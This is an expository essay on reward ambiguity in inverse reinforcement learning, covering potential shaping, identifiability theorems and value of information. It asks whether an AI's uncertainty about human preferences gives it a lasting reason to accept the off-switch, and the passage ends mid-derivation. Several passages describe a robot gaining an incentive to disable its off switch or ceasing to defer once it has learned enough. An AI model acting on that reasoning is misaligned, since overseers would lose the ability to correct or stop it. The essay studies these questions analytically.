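# Reward ambiguity that leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and whether it gives a learner a reason to defer

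## Learning what people want, and why uncertainty might make a machine defer

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from what they do, instead of being given a goal by a programmer. Several different goals usually fit everything the person has done, and some would still fit however long the system watched. This uncertainty interests AI safety researchers because a machine that is unsure what people want may have a reason to ask them first, or to let them stop it. Some people hope that the uncertainty will never go away, so the machine will always have a reason to defer.

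### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some state s. An agent picks an action a, and the world moves to a next state s' with a probability that depends only on s and a. A reward function R(s, a, s') gives a number to that step. The agent's goal is a high return, which is the total of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

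G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward of the first step, r₁ that of the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. A policy says which action to take in each state. Because what happens next is partly random, we compare policies by their expected return, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

Suppose Harriet carries a cup of coffee from her kitchen to her desk. (Harriet the human and Robbie the robot are names from the examples of Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a well-known AI textbook.) She can go through the hall, which takes two steps, but the floor is uneven, and one time in five she spills the coffee and the trip ends. She can also go through the garden, which takes three steps and is safe. She gets a reward of 10 for delivering the coffee and no other reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9,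 the expected return is 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2 through the hall and 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 through the garden, so the optimal policy goes through the garden. If Harriet were less patient, with γ below 0.8, the optimal policy would go through the hall.

### From behaviour back to rewards

Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a high return under a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from behaviour. Russell (2019) describes how he came to the idea of IRL in *Human Compatible*, his book on keeping control of AI. In 1997 he and two colleagues wanted to train simulated insects to move like real flies and cockroaches, but got stuck because they did not know what reward the real insects were maximising. While walking to the supermarket, he noticed that the slope and the broken paving changed his gait, and realised that they had the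 problem backwards, because they already had the insects' behaviour and needed to find the reward.

An IRL system need not settle on one answer. In the Bayesian version it begins with a prior probability for each candidate reward function and updates these by Bayes' rule:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

In Russell's illustration, Robbie is unsure how much Harriet prefers aisle seats to window seats. The airline gives her a window seat, and she accepts it without opening the seat map, though she was probably in no hurry. If she strongly preferred the aisle, she would have looked. So Robbie lowers the probability that she cares a lot about aisle seats and raises the probability that she hardly cares or prefers the window.

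Now let Robbie watch the coffee run. Harriet goes by the garden, and Robbie has three candidates for her reward function:

| Candidate | Return by the hall | Return by the garden |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery is worth 10 | 7.2 | 8.1 |
| Delivery is worth 20 | 14.4 | 16.2 |
| Stepping into the garden is worth 5, coffee nothing | 0 | 5 |

The garden route is best under all three candidates. If Harriet always takes the best route, each candidate assigns probability 1 to what Robbie saw, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged, no matter how many more mornings Robbie watches.

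This is called partial identifiability. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats it as normal in IRL, because several reward functions are typically consistent with a given source of data, even with infinite data. Doubling every reward is about the simplest change that this kind of behaviour cannot reveal. A subtler one is potential shaping, which adds a particular sort of bonus to each step and never alters which policies are optimal.

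Other evidence can remove some of the ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives this as one reason to combine data sources, since one may carry information about rewards that another lacks. For instance, if somebody levelled the hall floor, Harriet would switch to the hall if she cared about coffee (it would now be worth 9 against 8.1, on the first candidate), but not if she cared about the garden. She would switch under both coffee candidates, though, and her route would still be the same under both if more floors were repaired, so Robbie could not learn from it whether delivery is worth 10 or 20.

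### Deference and the off-switch game

Deference here means that a machine leaves a decision to a human when it could act directly, either by asking first or by allowing itself to be stopped. A programmer could order a machine to do this, or reward it for being switched off. The more interesting case is a machine that defers because it estimates that deferring serves its goal better than acting directly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the attempt to build such machines the "uncertainty approach" to safe agents.

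A robot that studied Harriet's mornings and adopted her reward function as its own would try to get coffee for itself. Russell instead proposes an assistance game, in which the robot's payoff is the same as the human's, but only the human knows her preferences.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) introduced the off-switch game, a very small assistance game. A robot is considering one action, a, whose value to the human, U_a, may be negative. The robot moves first and has three options. It can take the action at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

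| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U_a | U_a |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U_a |

The human knows U_a. The robot has only a probability distribution over it. If it decides alone, the best it can expect is the larger of E[U_a], the average of U_a under that distribution, and 0. The incentive to defer, written Δ, is the expected value of proposing and waiting minus that figure:

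Δ = E[value of proposing and waiting] − max(E[U_a], 0)

When Δ is positive the robot does better, by its own lights, to leave the human her switch.

Russell works through a case in which Robbie could book Harriet an expensive hotel. Robbie thinks its net value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. Booking straight away has an expected value of +10, and dropping the plan has a value of 0. If Robbie proposes the booking and waits, there is a 40 percent chance that Harriet dislikes the idea and stops it, for a value of 0, and a 60 percent chance that she approves, for an average value of 30. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking straight away, so Δ is 8. The whole gain comes from Harriet stopping the bookings she would dislike, which have a 40 percent chance of occurring and an average value of −20.

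Harriet's choice is useful to Robbie because it depends on U_a, which Robbie cannot see. If the switch instead went off at random with probability p, waiting would be worth (1 − p) × 10, which is never more than the 10 from booking at once.

She also has to choose reasonably well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the passenger an off switch. The car is fairly sure what it ought to do, and the toddler is a poor judge of it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that, if the human is only boundedly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty isn't sufficient, though, because a car with some doubt about what to do could still have good reason not to defer to a toddler.

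### The hopeful argument

Put the off-switch game together with partial identifiability and an attractive argument appears:

1. A machine that aims to satisfy human wishes, and is uncertain what they are, will defer to humans.
2. No amount of human behaviour can fully identify those wishes, so the machine will always be uncertain.
3. Therefore the machine will always defer to humans.

If reward ambiguity gave a learner a reason to defer, this apparent nuisance for machine learning would be a permanent safety feature. Greater intelligence would not remove it, because no learner can extract information that the data do not contain.

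The first step belongs to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, though they state it with more care. Deference, on their account, comes from two things together: uncertainty about the human's preferences, and the assumption that the human is effective at acting on them. Their theorem about when Δ is positive also concerns uncertainty of a specific sort, over whether the proposed action is better or worse for the human than switching off. And they point out that theirs is a one-shot game in which the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. Given another source, the robot might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it can elsewhere and then decide for itself. (A related worry, which goes by the name of fully updated deference, is that a machine stops deferring once it has learned all it can from people.)

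Support for the second step comes from the formal work on IRL and from several remarks by Russell. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that the machine may learn more about human values but "may never achieve complete certainty". In *Human Compatible*, he expects machines to be "perennially uncertain" about human preferences. By the fall of 2022 he was firmer, telling an interviewer in a piece published by Skeptic that the machine's uncertainty about human objectives "is permanent". His reasons go beyond the mathematics of reward functions. People are numerous and varied, many are not yet born, and they are often unsure what they want.

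Russell (2019) takes the third step in full. Writing in the New York Times that October, he said that uncertainty about objectives implies that "no matter how intelligent they become, machines will always defer to humans". The opening chapter of *Human Compatible* contains nearly the same claim, with "necessarily" in place of "always".

Later in the book, he is more guarded. He asks whether learning more about Harriet will eventually make Robbie stop deferring, and answers "yes and yes". The first yes covers the harmless case, in which Robbie's prior gives some probability to Harriet's true preferences. He will in time become certain of them, and Harriet will never have reason to switch him off. The second yes covers the case in which the prior excludes her true preferences, so Robbie may become certain of something false. For example, if Harriet values paperclips at 12 cents each but Robbie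 has only considered values between 25 and 75 cents, he will settle on 25, stop asking, and be wrong. Both answers are hard to reconcile with permanent uncertainty or permanent deference.

Russell's later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, is more careful still. It credits the uncertain robot with a "non-negative" incentive to allow itself to be switched off, which means the incentive could be zero. Russell also grants that uncertainty which nothing can resolve makes no difference to a decision, because the machine can average its candidate objectives and act on the result as though it were certain. He adds that this is invalid when further evidence about the true objective may arrive. His considered case for deference therefore depends on a continuing flow of information from people to machines, which permanent uncertainty alone does not supply. The newspaper version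 of his argument is the one that makes the hope attractive, and it does infer permanent deference from permanent uncertainty, though it would be unfair to hold him to it.

One of Russell's own examples shows where that move needs checking. In the paperclip game, Harriet values a paperclip at some amount between nothing and a dollar, and a staple at the rest of the dollar. She makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, while Robbie watches. Robbie then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. When both play as well as they can given what the other is doing, Harriet makes two staples whenever a paperclip is worth less than 44.6 cents to her, and Robbie responds with 90 staples. He has no idea whether she values a paperclip at 5 cents or at 40. Ninety staples is the right answer in both cases. Russell remarks that Robbie never learns Harriet's preferences exactly but learns enough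 to act optimally on her behalf. (Strictly speaking, there is a sliver between 44.4 and 44.6 cents where 50 of each would suit her better, by 11 cents at most.)

Robbie is as uncertain about the price as step 2 requires, but hardly any of that uncertainty affects what he should do. The same is true of the coffee run, where Harriet's best route is through the garden under all three candidates, as long as the house stays as it is. This is policy-invariant ambiguity, meaning uncertainty among reward functions that share an optimal policy, given the environment and the available options. Robbie's doubt about the hotel was decision-relevant ambiguity, meaning uncertainty among reward functions that have no optimal policy in common, given the available options. Booking was the best choice under some of the values he considered possible and a mistake under others.

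The support for step 1 comes from cases like the hotel. Step 2 shows only that some ambiguity will remain, and much of the ambiguity that IRL theory guarantees looks like the choice between a reward of 10 and a reward of 20 for a cup of coffee. Does "never identified" still lead to "always defers" if the remaining ambiguity never changes the best action?

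## Which changes to a reward function leave the best policy the same

Whether reward ambiguity is usually as harmless as Robbie's doubt about the value of Harriet's coffee depends on which changes to a reward function leave the best policy the same, and which changes can't be detected from human behaviour. If the undetectable changes all leave the best policy the same, the ambiguity is policy-invariant, however large it seems.

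### Potential shaping

Programmers often add bonuses to a reward function so that an agent learns faster, for example by giving a robot a small reward whenever it gets closer to its goal. But a bonus can change the best policy. If the robot gets a bonus for every step toward the goal and no penalty for stepping away, its best policy may be to walk in circles. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 and proved that it avoids this problem.

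To shape a reward function, choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential. Terminal states, where the task is over and no more reward arrives, must have a potential of zero. Then change the reward of each step to

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The agent collects the discounted potential of each state it enters and hands back the potential of each state it leaves. Over a whole path nearly all of this cancels. For a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, the added terms come to

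[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The +γΦ(s₁) from the opening step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the step after it, and the same happens all the way along (mathematicians call this a telescoping sum). If the path ends in a terminal state, Φ(sₙ) is zero. If it never ends, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows, because γ is below 1 and Φ takes only finitely many values in a world with finitely many states. Either way,

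G' = G − Φ(s₀)

So the return falls by Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Because the policy doesn't affect the start state, every policy's expected return from s₀ falls by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

For example, suppose an agent at s₀ can go left to state A or right to state B, and takes one more step from there to the end. Going left pays 0 and then 10. Going right pays 5 and then 0. With γ = 0.9 the returns are 9 and 5. Now shape the rewards with Φ(s₀) = 3, Φ(A) = −10 and Φ(B) = 20:

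| | Reward of step 1 | Reward of step 2 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, original | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Right, original | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Left, shaped | 0 + 0.9 × (−10) − 3 = −12 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 6 |
| Right, shaped | 5 + 0.9 × 20 − 3 = 20 | 0 − 20 = −20 | 2 |

Shaping lowers both returns by exactly 3, so the difference between them stays the same. Someone who saw only the first step would infer very different preferences, because left goes from slightly worse than right to much worse there, but the second step cancels that change.

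The converse also holds. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if the returns of two reward functions differ by the same constant on every trajectory (a full sequence of states and actions) from some start state, then one reward function is a potential shaping of the other.

If a task never ends, adding the same constant to the reward at every step is potential shaping with the same Φ in every state. In a task that can end, Φ must be zero at the end, so a constant bonus or penalty per step is not potential shaping and can change the best policy. For instance, if Harriet lost 2 at each step, and any spill came at the end of the hall, the hall would be worth 3.4 to her and the garden only 2.7.

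### Scaling, redistribution and freedom below the top

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c multiplies every expected return by c, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This is why a reward of 10 for a coffee leads to the same route as a reward of 20 when every other reward is doubled too.

A less obvious change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Joar Skalse, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, Russell and colleagues, introduced it as S'-redistribution. It allows any change that preserves each action's average reward in each state, taken over the possible next states. On the last step through the hall, Harriet gets 10 for a delivery, which has probability 0.8, and 0 for a spill, so the average is 8. A reward of 12 for a delivery and −8 for a spill also averages 8. An agent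 that maximises expected return has the same best actions under both rewards, as long as the floor, and so the chance of a spill, doesn't change. The rewards of impossible steps can take any value, since those steps have probability zero. Redistribution is possible only if rewards depend on the next state.

Two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and redistribution turns one into the other. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states this theorem and credits the proof to earlier work.

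Far more changes are possible if only the best policy has to stay the same. If we add a third option to the example, going straight on, the returns might be 9 for left, 5 for right and 3 for straight on. A reward function with returns of 9 for left, −100 for right and 8.9 for straight on has the same optimal policy, even though it reverses the order of the other two options and changes the gaps between the returns.

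Skalse and colleagues call changes of this wider kind optimality-preserving transformations. The recipe is to choose any number Ψ(s) for each state, which will be the new best expected return from there, and then to set the rewards so that

E[R'(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when a was an optimal action in s under the old rewards. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as picking an arbitrary new value function and adjusting the rewards to respect it. The old best actions must achieve Ψ(s) exactly. Every other action must fall short, but by as much or as little as you like.

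The safe bonuses of 1999 preserve the whole ranking of policies, although many other changes would keep the same policies optimal while reordering the rest. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains why. Suppose a bonus F preserves the optimal policies of every reward function you add it to. If the reward is zero everywhere, all policies tie for best, so they must still tie after you add F. F therefore gives every policy the same expected return, and adding it to any other reward function shifts the returns of all policies equally. You need to know which actions were best to begin with if you want to reorder the lower-ranked policies and be sure that the optimal ones stay the same.

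| Change to the reward function | Effect on expected returns | Ranking of all policies | Optimal policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | All fall by Φ(s₀) | Same | Same |
| Positive scaling by c | All multiply by c | Same | Same |
| Redistribution over successor states | None | Same | Same |
| Optimality-preserving changes in general | Almost any, if the best stay best | Can change | Same |

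Researchers use these equivalences in practice. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) searches through the potential shapings of a learned reward function for a version that is easier for people to read, using a neural network to represent Φ. *STARC* (2023) measures how far apart two reward functions are. It replaces each with a standard representative, chosen so that two reward functions get the same representative exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and redistribution. Both methods make sense only because the differences they ignore don't affect which policy is best.

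### What unlimited data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues also give a test for when ambiguity matters. They treat a source of human data as a function f, which takes the person's true reward function R* and returns data. With unlimited data, a reasonable learner converges to some reward function R' that would have produced the same data. What somebody then does with R' is another function, g. For instance, g might return an optimal policy. The use g tolerates the ambiguity of the source f if, for every such R',

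f(R') = f(R*) implies g(R') = g(R*)

A use tolerates the ambiguity when all the reward functions compatible with the data give the same output. If the data is Harriet's route, Robbie's three candidates all give the same answer for which route to recommend through the house as it stands, so that use tolerates the ambiguity. Estimating how much she would pay for a coffee machine does not, because the candidates give different answers. Further processing of the data won't help, since reward functions that produce identical data also produce identical results in any calculation from that data.

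Skalse and colleagues prove that the policy of a human who always acts optimally determines her reward function up to optimality-preserving transformations. Her policy shows which actions are best but not how much worse the others are. These transformations are the widest class in the table above, and a robot that only needs to find an optimal policy doesn't have to narrow down the reward function any further.

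The theorem assumes that when several actions tie for best, she takes each of them some of the time. Without this assumption, the learner could never rule out a reward function that is zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal under it. The theorem also assumes that her policy depends only on which actions are optimal. Otherwise, she could in principle encode her reward function in the decimal digits of the probability with which she picks one of two tied actions. The theorem concerns her whole policy, including what she would do in states she never visits. If Robbie sees only the paths she takes, the rewards elsewhere can vary even more, as long as she couldn't earn more by leaving those paths.

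Real people make mistakes, and the usual models of this make the human more informative. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses action a in state s with probability

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β A(s, a))

where A(s, a) is the advantage of the action, meaning its expected return minus the best available from that state if she acts optimally afterwards. The number β is the inverse temperature, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. A closely related model, maximum causal entropy, supposes that she maximises her return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. Skalse and colleagues prove that under either model, with β known, her policy determines her reward function up to potential shaping and redistribution.

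In the left/right example, a Boltzmann-rational person's choices reveal the scale of her rewards. Left beats right by 4, so with β = 0.5 she goes left with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88 percent. If all her rewards were twice as large, she would go left 98 percent of the time. Robbie can therefore work out the gap from how often she errs. A perfect human would go left every time, whether the gap was 4 or 400. Potential shaping leaves the gap at 4, since 6 − 2 = 9 − 5, so it doesn't change her choices. The inferred scale is only as reliable as the assumed β, because doubling all the rewards and halving β gives exactly the same behaviour.

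It follows that a learner using either model of human error ends up, in the limit, with a reward function that ranks every policy correctly, provided the model of the human is right. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* draws this conclusion explicitly. It counts against the hopeful argument, at least in the environment where the learning took place, because the learner can know how every policy compares with every other even though it will never identify the reward function.

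A learner can also ask people what they prefer instead of watching them. Suppose Harriet compares lotteries over trajectories, such as a 70 percent chance of one trip and a 30 percent chance of another. By a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, such preferences determine her return function up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. Skalse and colleagues show that they leave three things about the rewards of single steps undetermined: positive scaling, the rewards of steps that can never be reached, and potential shaping in which Φ has the same value at every start state. Φ is restricted in this way because Harriet may compare trips that begin in different places. None of the three affects the ranking of policies.

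Redistribution is not on that list because choices between lotteries can reveal it. Suppose Harriet can choose between the garden, which is safe, and a gamble that ends in either a delivery or a spill in the hall. If her rewards are 10 for a delivery and 0 for a spill, she is indifferent when the chance of delivery is 90 percent. If they are 12 and −8, she is indifferent at 85 percent. Watching her walk through a hall where the chance is always 80 percent could not distinguish the two reward functions.

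| Unlimited data from | What stays open | Does it fix the ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | All optimality-preserving changes | No, only the top |
| A Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy policy, β known | Potential shaping, redistribution | Yes |
| Preferences over lotteries of trajectories | Potential shaping with equal Φ at all start states, positive scaling, rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |

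Some sources leave the best policy undetermined. Suppose Harriet ranks whole trips and never makes a mistake. She puts a delivery through the hall above a delivery through the garden, and both above a spill. This ranking fits returns of 9, 8.1 and 0, which make the garden her best route, since the hall is worth only 7.2 on average. But it also fits returns of 9, 5 and 0, which make the hall best. Her rankings give the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them, and the distances matter when a route's outcome depends on chance. This ambiguity is decision-relevant, and more rankings of the same trips won't remove it. Skalse and colleagues find that most sources are good enough for computing an optimal policy in a fixed environment, with noiseless comparisons the notable exception. Comparisons with Boltzmann errors are better, since a learner can infer the distances from the error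 rates. If the comparisons also cover fragments of trajectories, including the option of stopping at once, the learner can infer the reward of every possible step.

Combining data sources often narrows down the reward function less than one might hope because, as Skalse and colleagues note, most sources leave similar ambiguities as long as the environment stays fixed. These shared ambiguities mostly don't affect which policy is best in that environment.

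I would put more weight on two of the paper's other caveats. First, human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or perfectly Boltzmann-rational, and a learner with the wrong model of human error can converge on the wrong reward function. Second, reinforcement learning often fails to find the best policy, and then the reward function's ranking of the other policies matters. A robot that learned from a perfect demonstrator might end up with the reward function under which going straight on returns 8.9. If it settles for going straight on as nearly optimal, it loses 6 instead of the 0.1 implied by that reward function.

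### From one reward function to a class of them

Ng and Russell studied in 2000 which reward functions make an observed policy optimal, and pointed out that the all-zero reward function makes every policy optimal. In 2021 Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch analysed the maximum-entropy case. Economists had reached much the same result earlier. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, traces it to work by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002 on dynamic discrete choice models. In these models people choose optimally, but random shocks that the researcher can't see affect what each option is worth to them. Kang shows that, with suitable conventions, these models and maximum-entropy IRL predict exactly the same behaviour.

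Rewards in this literature usually depend only on the state and action, so redistribution does not apply and potential shaping is the only remaining change that preserves behaviour. Two reward functions then produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by a term of the form Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')]. Adding such a term preserves behaviour because it adds Φ(s) to the value of every action in state s. This multiplies every exp(value) there by the same factor, which cancels when you calculate the action probabilities.

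Economists often pick one reward function from the class by a convention called a normalisation. For example, they might set the reward of one known action in each state, the anchor, to zero. In the left/right example, suppose the anchor is right at s₀ and the only available action at A and at B. Then the only unknown reward is the one for going left, which can be inferred from the choice frequencies to be 4. The returns become 4 and 0 instead of 9 and 5, which is potential shaping with Φ(s₀) = 5.

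Kang proves that an anchor always identifies the reward function uniquely, given the person's policy, the dynamics and the discount factor. He stresses that the anchor is a normalisation and does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. This matters for the hopeful argument because a learner could adopt an anchor and remove all its uncertainty about the reward function without learning anything new about Harriet. If the only question is which policy to follow in the same environment, it is hard to see how uncertainty that a normalisation can remove could be a reason to ask her anything.

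A researcher can compare policies without knowing the true reward function. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses the logarithm of the person's choice probabilities in place of her rewards. With β = 1, she goes left about 98.2 percent of the time, so the logarithms are −0.018 for left and −4.018 for right. They differ by 4, as the true returns do. This substitution preserves the difference in return between any two policies, provided that the dynamics and the discount factor are the same as when she made her choices. It also lets a researcher predict how she would choose if she had fewer options.

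Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, when states and actions are continuous, a maximum-entropy expert's behaviour determines her reward only up to potential shaping and changes on events that have probability zero under her policy. A driver who picks steering angles from a smooth distribution has zero probability of choosing exactly 12 degrees, so a learner cannot infer from her driving what that angle is worth. This is harmless if the robot also spreads its choices smoothly. A robot that can pick an exact angle might find a spurious reward there, so the learner needs an assumption that rules this out. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Learners cannot detect changes to the weights that amount to potential shaping or to changes on zero-probability events, however much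 data they have. The squared error in the rest of the estimate falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n demonstrations.

This reassuring pattern does not hold in games. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it, such as a ranger and a poacher. If the ranger never changes her patrol, she can learn only the poacher's average reward for each site under that patrol, up to a constant. Suppose she guards a site half of the time. A poacher who gets 10 there when it is unguarded and 0 when it is guarded averages 5, as does one who gets 5 either way. The two behave identically under this patrol, but guarding the site every day would deter only the first.

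Both reward functions explain everything the ranger has seen but can call for different patrols, so her ambiguity is decision-relevant. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games this ambiguity can persist however many rounds the learner observes. If it watches only one fixed pair of policies, no method can guarantee, with probability above one half, that the leader's loss will fall below a certain fixed level. With their method, the leader deliberately varies her policy and observes how the follower responds, and her loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds.

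## Why asking is worth nothing when every hypothesis recommends the same policy

Asking Harriet a question can help Robbie only if some answer would change what he does. If one policy is best under every reward function he considers possible, no answer would change his choice, so asking is worth exactly nothing to him, however little he knows about her rewards. The proof takes a few lines, and the off-switch game theorem is a special case of this result.

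### The value of learning the reward function

Suppose Robbie must choose one policy from a finite set. Let J_R(π) be the expected return of policy π if Harriet's true reward function is R. Robbie doesn't know R, but he has a probability for each possibility. If he chooses now, he should take the policy with the highest average return, which gives him max E[J_R(π)]. If somebody told him R before he chose, he would take the best policy for that R, and in advance he expects this to give him E[max J_R(π)]. The value of information is the difference:

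VOI = E[max J_R(π)] − max E[J_R(π)]

Here max means the maximum over policies, and E means the average over reward functions. VOI is never negative, and it is zero exactly when some policy is optimal with probability one.

To prove this, let π̂ be the policy Robbie would choose now. His regret under R is the return he would miss by sticking with it:

regret(R) = max J_R(π) − J_R(π̂)

Since π̂ has the highest average return, VOI is the average regret, E[regret(R)]. Regret can't be negative, because π̂ is itself one of the policies in the maximum, so VOI can't be negative either. If VOI is zero, this non-negative regret must be zero with probability one, which means π̂ is optimal with probability one. Conversely, if some policy π* is optimal with probability one, then E[max J_R(π)] equals E[J_R(π*)], which is at most the highest average return of any policy. VOI is then at most zero, and since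 it can't be negative, it is zero.

If Robbie gives equal probability to the three candidate reward functions for the coffee run, the garden route averages (8.1 + 16.2 + 5)/3, or about 9.77, and the hall route averages 7.2. Knowing the true reward function would also give him 9.77 on average, because he would go by the garden whichever one was true.

Before Robbie had seen Harriet's route, he might also have considered a fourth candidate, in which delivery is worth 10 but stepping into the garden is worth −5 to her. The hall then gives 7.2 and the garden 3.1. If all four candidates are equally likely, the garden averages 8.1 and the hall 7.2, so Robbie would pick the garden. Knowing R would give him 9.125 on average, so VOI is 1.025, which equals a one-in-four chance of a regret of 4.1. Harriet then walks out through the garden. If she always takes her best route, this rules out the fourth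 candidate, and VOI drops to zero even though three very different accounts of her preferences remain.

VOI is also zero for any set of candidates that differ only by the transformations of the previous section, as long as the environment stays the same. This holds whether Robbie thinks an unknown potential shifts all returns by somewhere between −1 and 1 or by somewhere between minus a million and a million.

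Like Russell, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let a robot act on its average reward function only if it can't learn anything more about the rewards. That condition is unnecessary when the candidate reward functions share an optimal policy. Even if the robot learned the true reward function, the policy it chose using the average would still be optimal.

The shared policy has to be optimal under all the hypotheses. It isn't enough for each pair of hypotheses to share an optimal policy. Suppose there are three routes and three equally likely reward functions. Each reward function assigns 6 to a different route and 9 to the other two. Any two of the reward functions share a best route, but no route is best under all three. Each route averages 8 and knowing R would give 9, so VOI is 1.

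### Hints and partial answers

Robbie will rarely learn R outright. More often he gets a signal S, such as an answer to a question or a glimpse of Harriet's diary, and updates on it. The value of the signal is

VOI(S) = E[max E[J_R(π) | S]] − max E[J_R(π)]

where the inner average is over the reward functions that remain plausible after the signal. This lies between zero and VOI. It can't be negative, since Robbie may always ignore the signal and use π̂. It can't exceed VOI, since somebody who knows R can do at least as well as somebody who has only a hint of it. So if learning R outright is worth nothing, every hint about R is worth nothing too. (The signal must bear only on R. News that the hall floor is now level could be valuable for other reasons.)

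A signal can also be worthless when R itself would be worth knowing. In the off-switch game, the hotel's value to Harriet is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Suppose Robbie can find out whether it is above or below 50. Above 50, he books. Below 50, the average value is 5, so he still books, and the signal is no use to him. A signal that separates values above and below 20 is useful because it can change his decision. Below 20 the average is −10, so he drops the plan. Above 20, which has a 40 percent chance, the average is 40, so he expects 16 overall instead of the 10 he expects without a signal. Learning only whether the value is positive or negative gives him 18, the same as learning the exact figure. A signal is worthless exactly when one policy is still among the best after every possible reading.

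*Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) applies the same principle to a learning agent deciding which actions to try. It states that if new knowledge "does not change the agent's policy, then future rewards would not change". The agent can gain from a discovery only if its preferred action turns out to be worse than the runner-up, or another action turns out to be better than the preferred one.

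*Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers an agent that must give up some reward to observe its rewards, and points out that it should never do this for a step it can't avoid. If Harriet gets some unknown pleasure from leaving the kitchen, that pleasure adds the same amount to the route to the hall and the route to the garden, so Robbie shouldn't give up any reward to find out how much.

### Good's theorem

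Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous to the theorem of non-negative expected value of information". Philosophers usually name that theorem after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a note on it in 1967. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms traces the idea to two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s and never published.

The theorem is roughly that a rational agent that can make a free observation before choosing should expect to do at least as well by making it. Ahmed and Salow explain the proof with an analogy in *Don't Look Now*. A government wants the highest possible total income and can either impose one tax regime on the whole United States or choose a regime separately for each state. If it picks the best regime for each state, the total is at least as high as under any single nationwide regime, because no state does worse. The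 states stand for the possible observations and the tax regimes for the available acts. The two approaches give the same total exactly when one nationwide regime is best in every state.

Skyrms gives the matching condition for an experiment with two possible results. The gain is zero if both results lead to the same choice or if the agent is already certain of the result. Otherwise, it is positive.

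The theorem assumes that observing uses up no money, time or opportunities, and that it does not alter the thing observed. Skyrms illustrates the second assumption with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it. The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, doubts that real AI systems will meet this last condition. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and a system that gives any probability to updating wrongly will sometimes expect to do better by refusing free information.

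Ahmed and Salow give their own counterexample. You glance at an unmarked clock with a single hand and 60 possible positions, and you can tell where the hand points only to within one position. If it points at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so you pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the position is even, and you lose. If the hand points at an even position, you buy the same bet on odd and lose again. If this disputed account of what you learn is right, you would do better not to look.

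These objections weaken the claim that looking never hurts, but they largely don't affect the zero result. In the clock example, a bad inference costs you money because the best bet depends on where the hand is. If Robbie's best policy is the same under every reward function he considers possible, then no beliefs about those reward functions, however badly formed, can make another policy look strictly better. As long as he keeps to that policy when another appears to tie with it, an observation can't help or hurt him, whether it is accurate or misleading.

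### The off-switch game as the two-option case

In the off-switch game the robot's two direct options are worth U_a and 0. If the human never makes a mistake, proposing the action and waiting gets whichever of the two is better, so

Δ = E[max(U_a, 0)] − max(E[U_a], 0)

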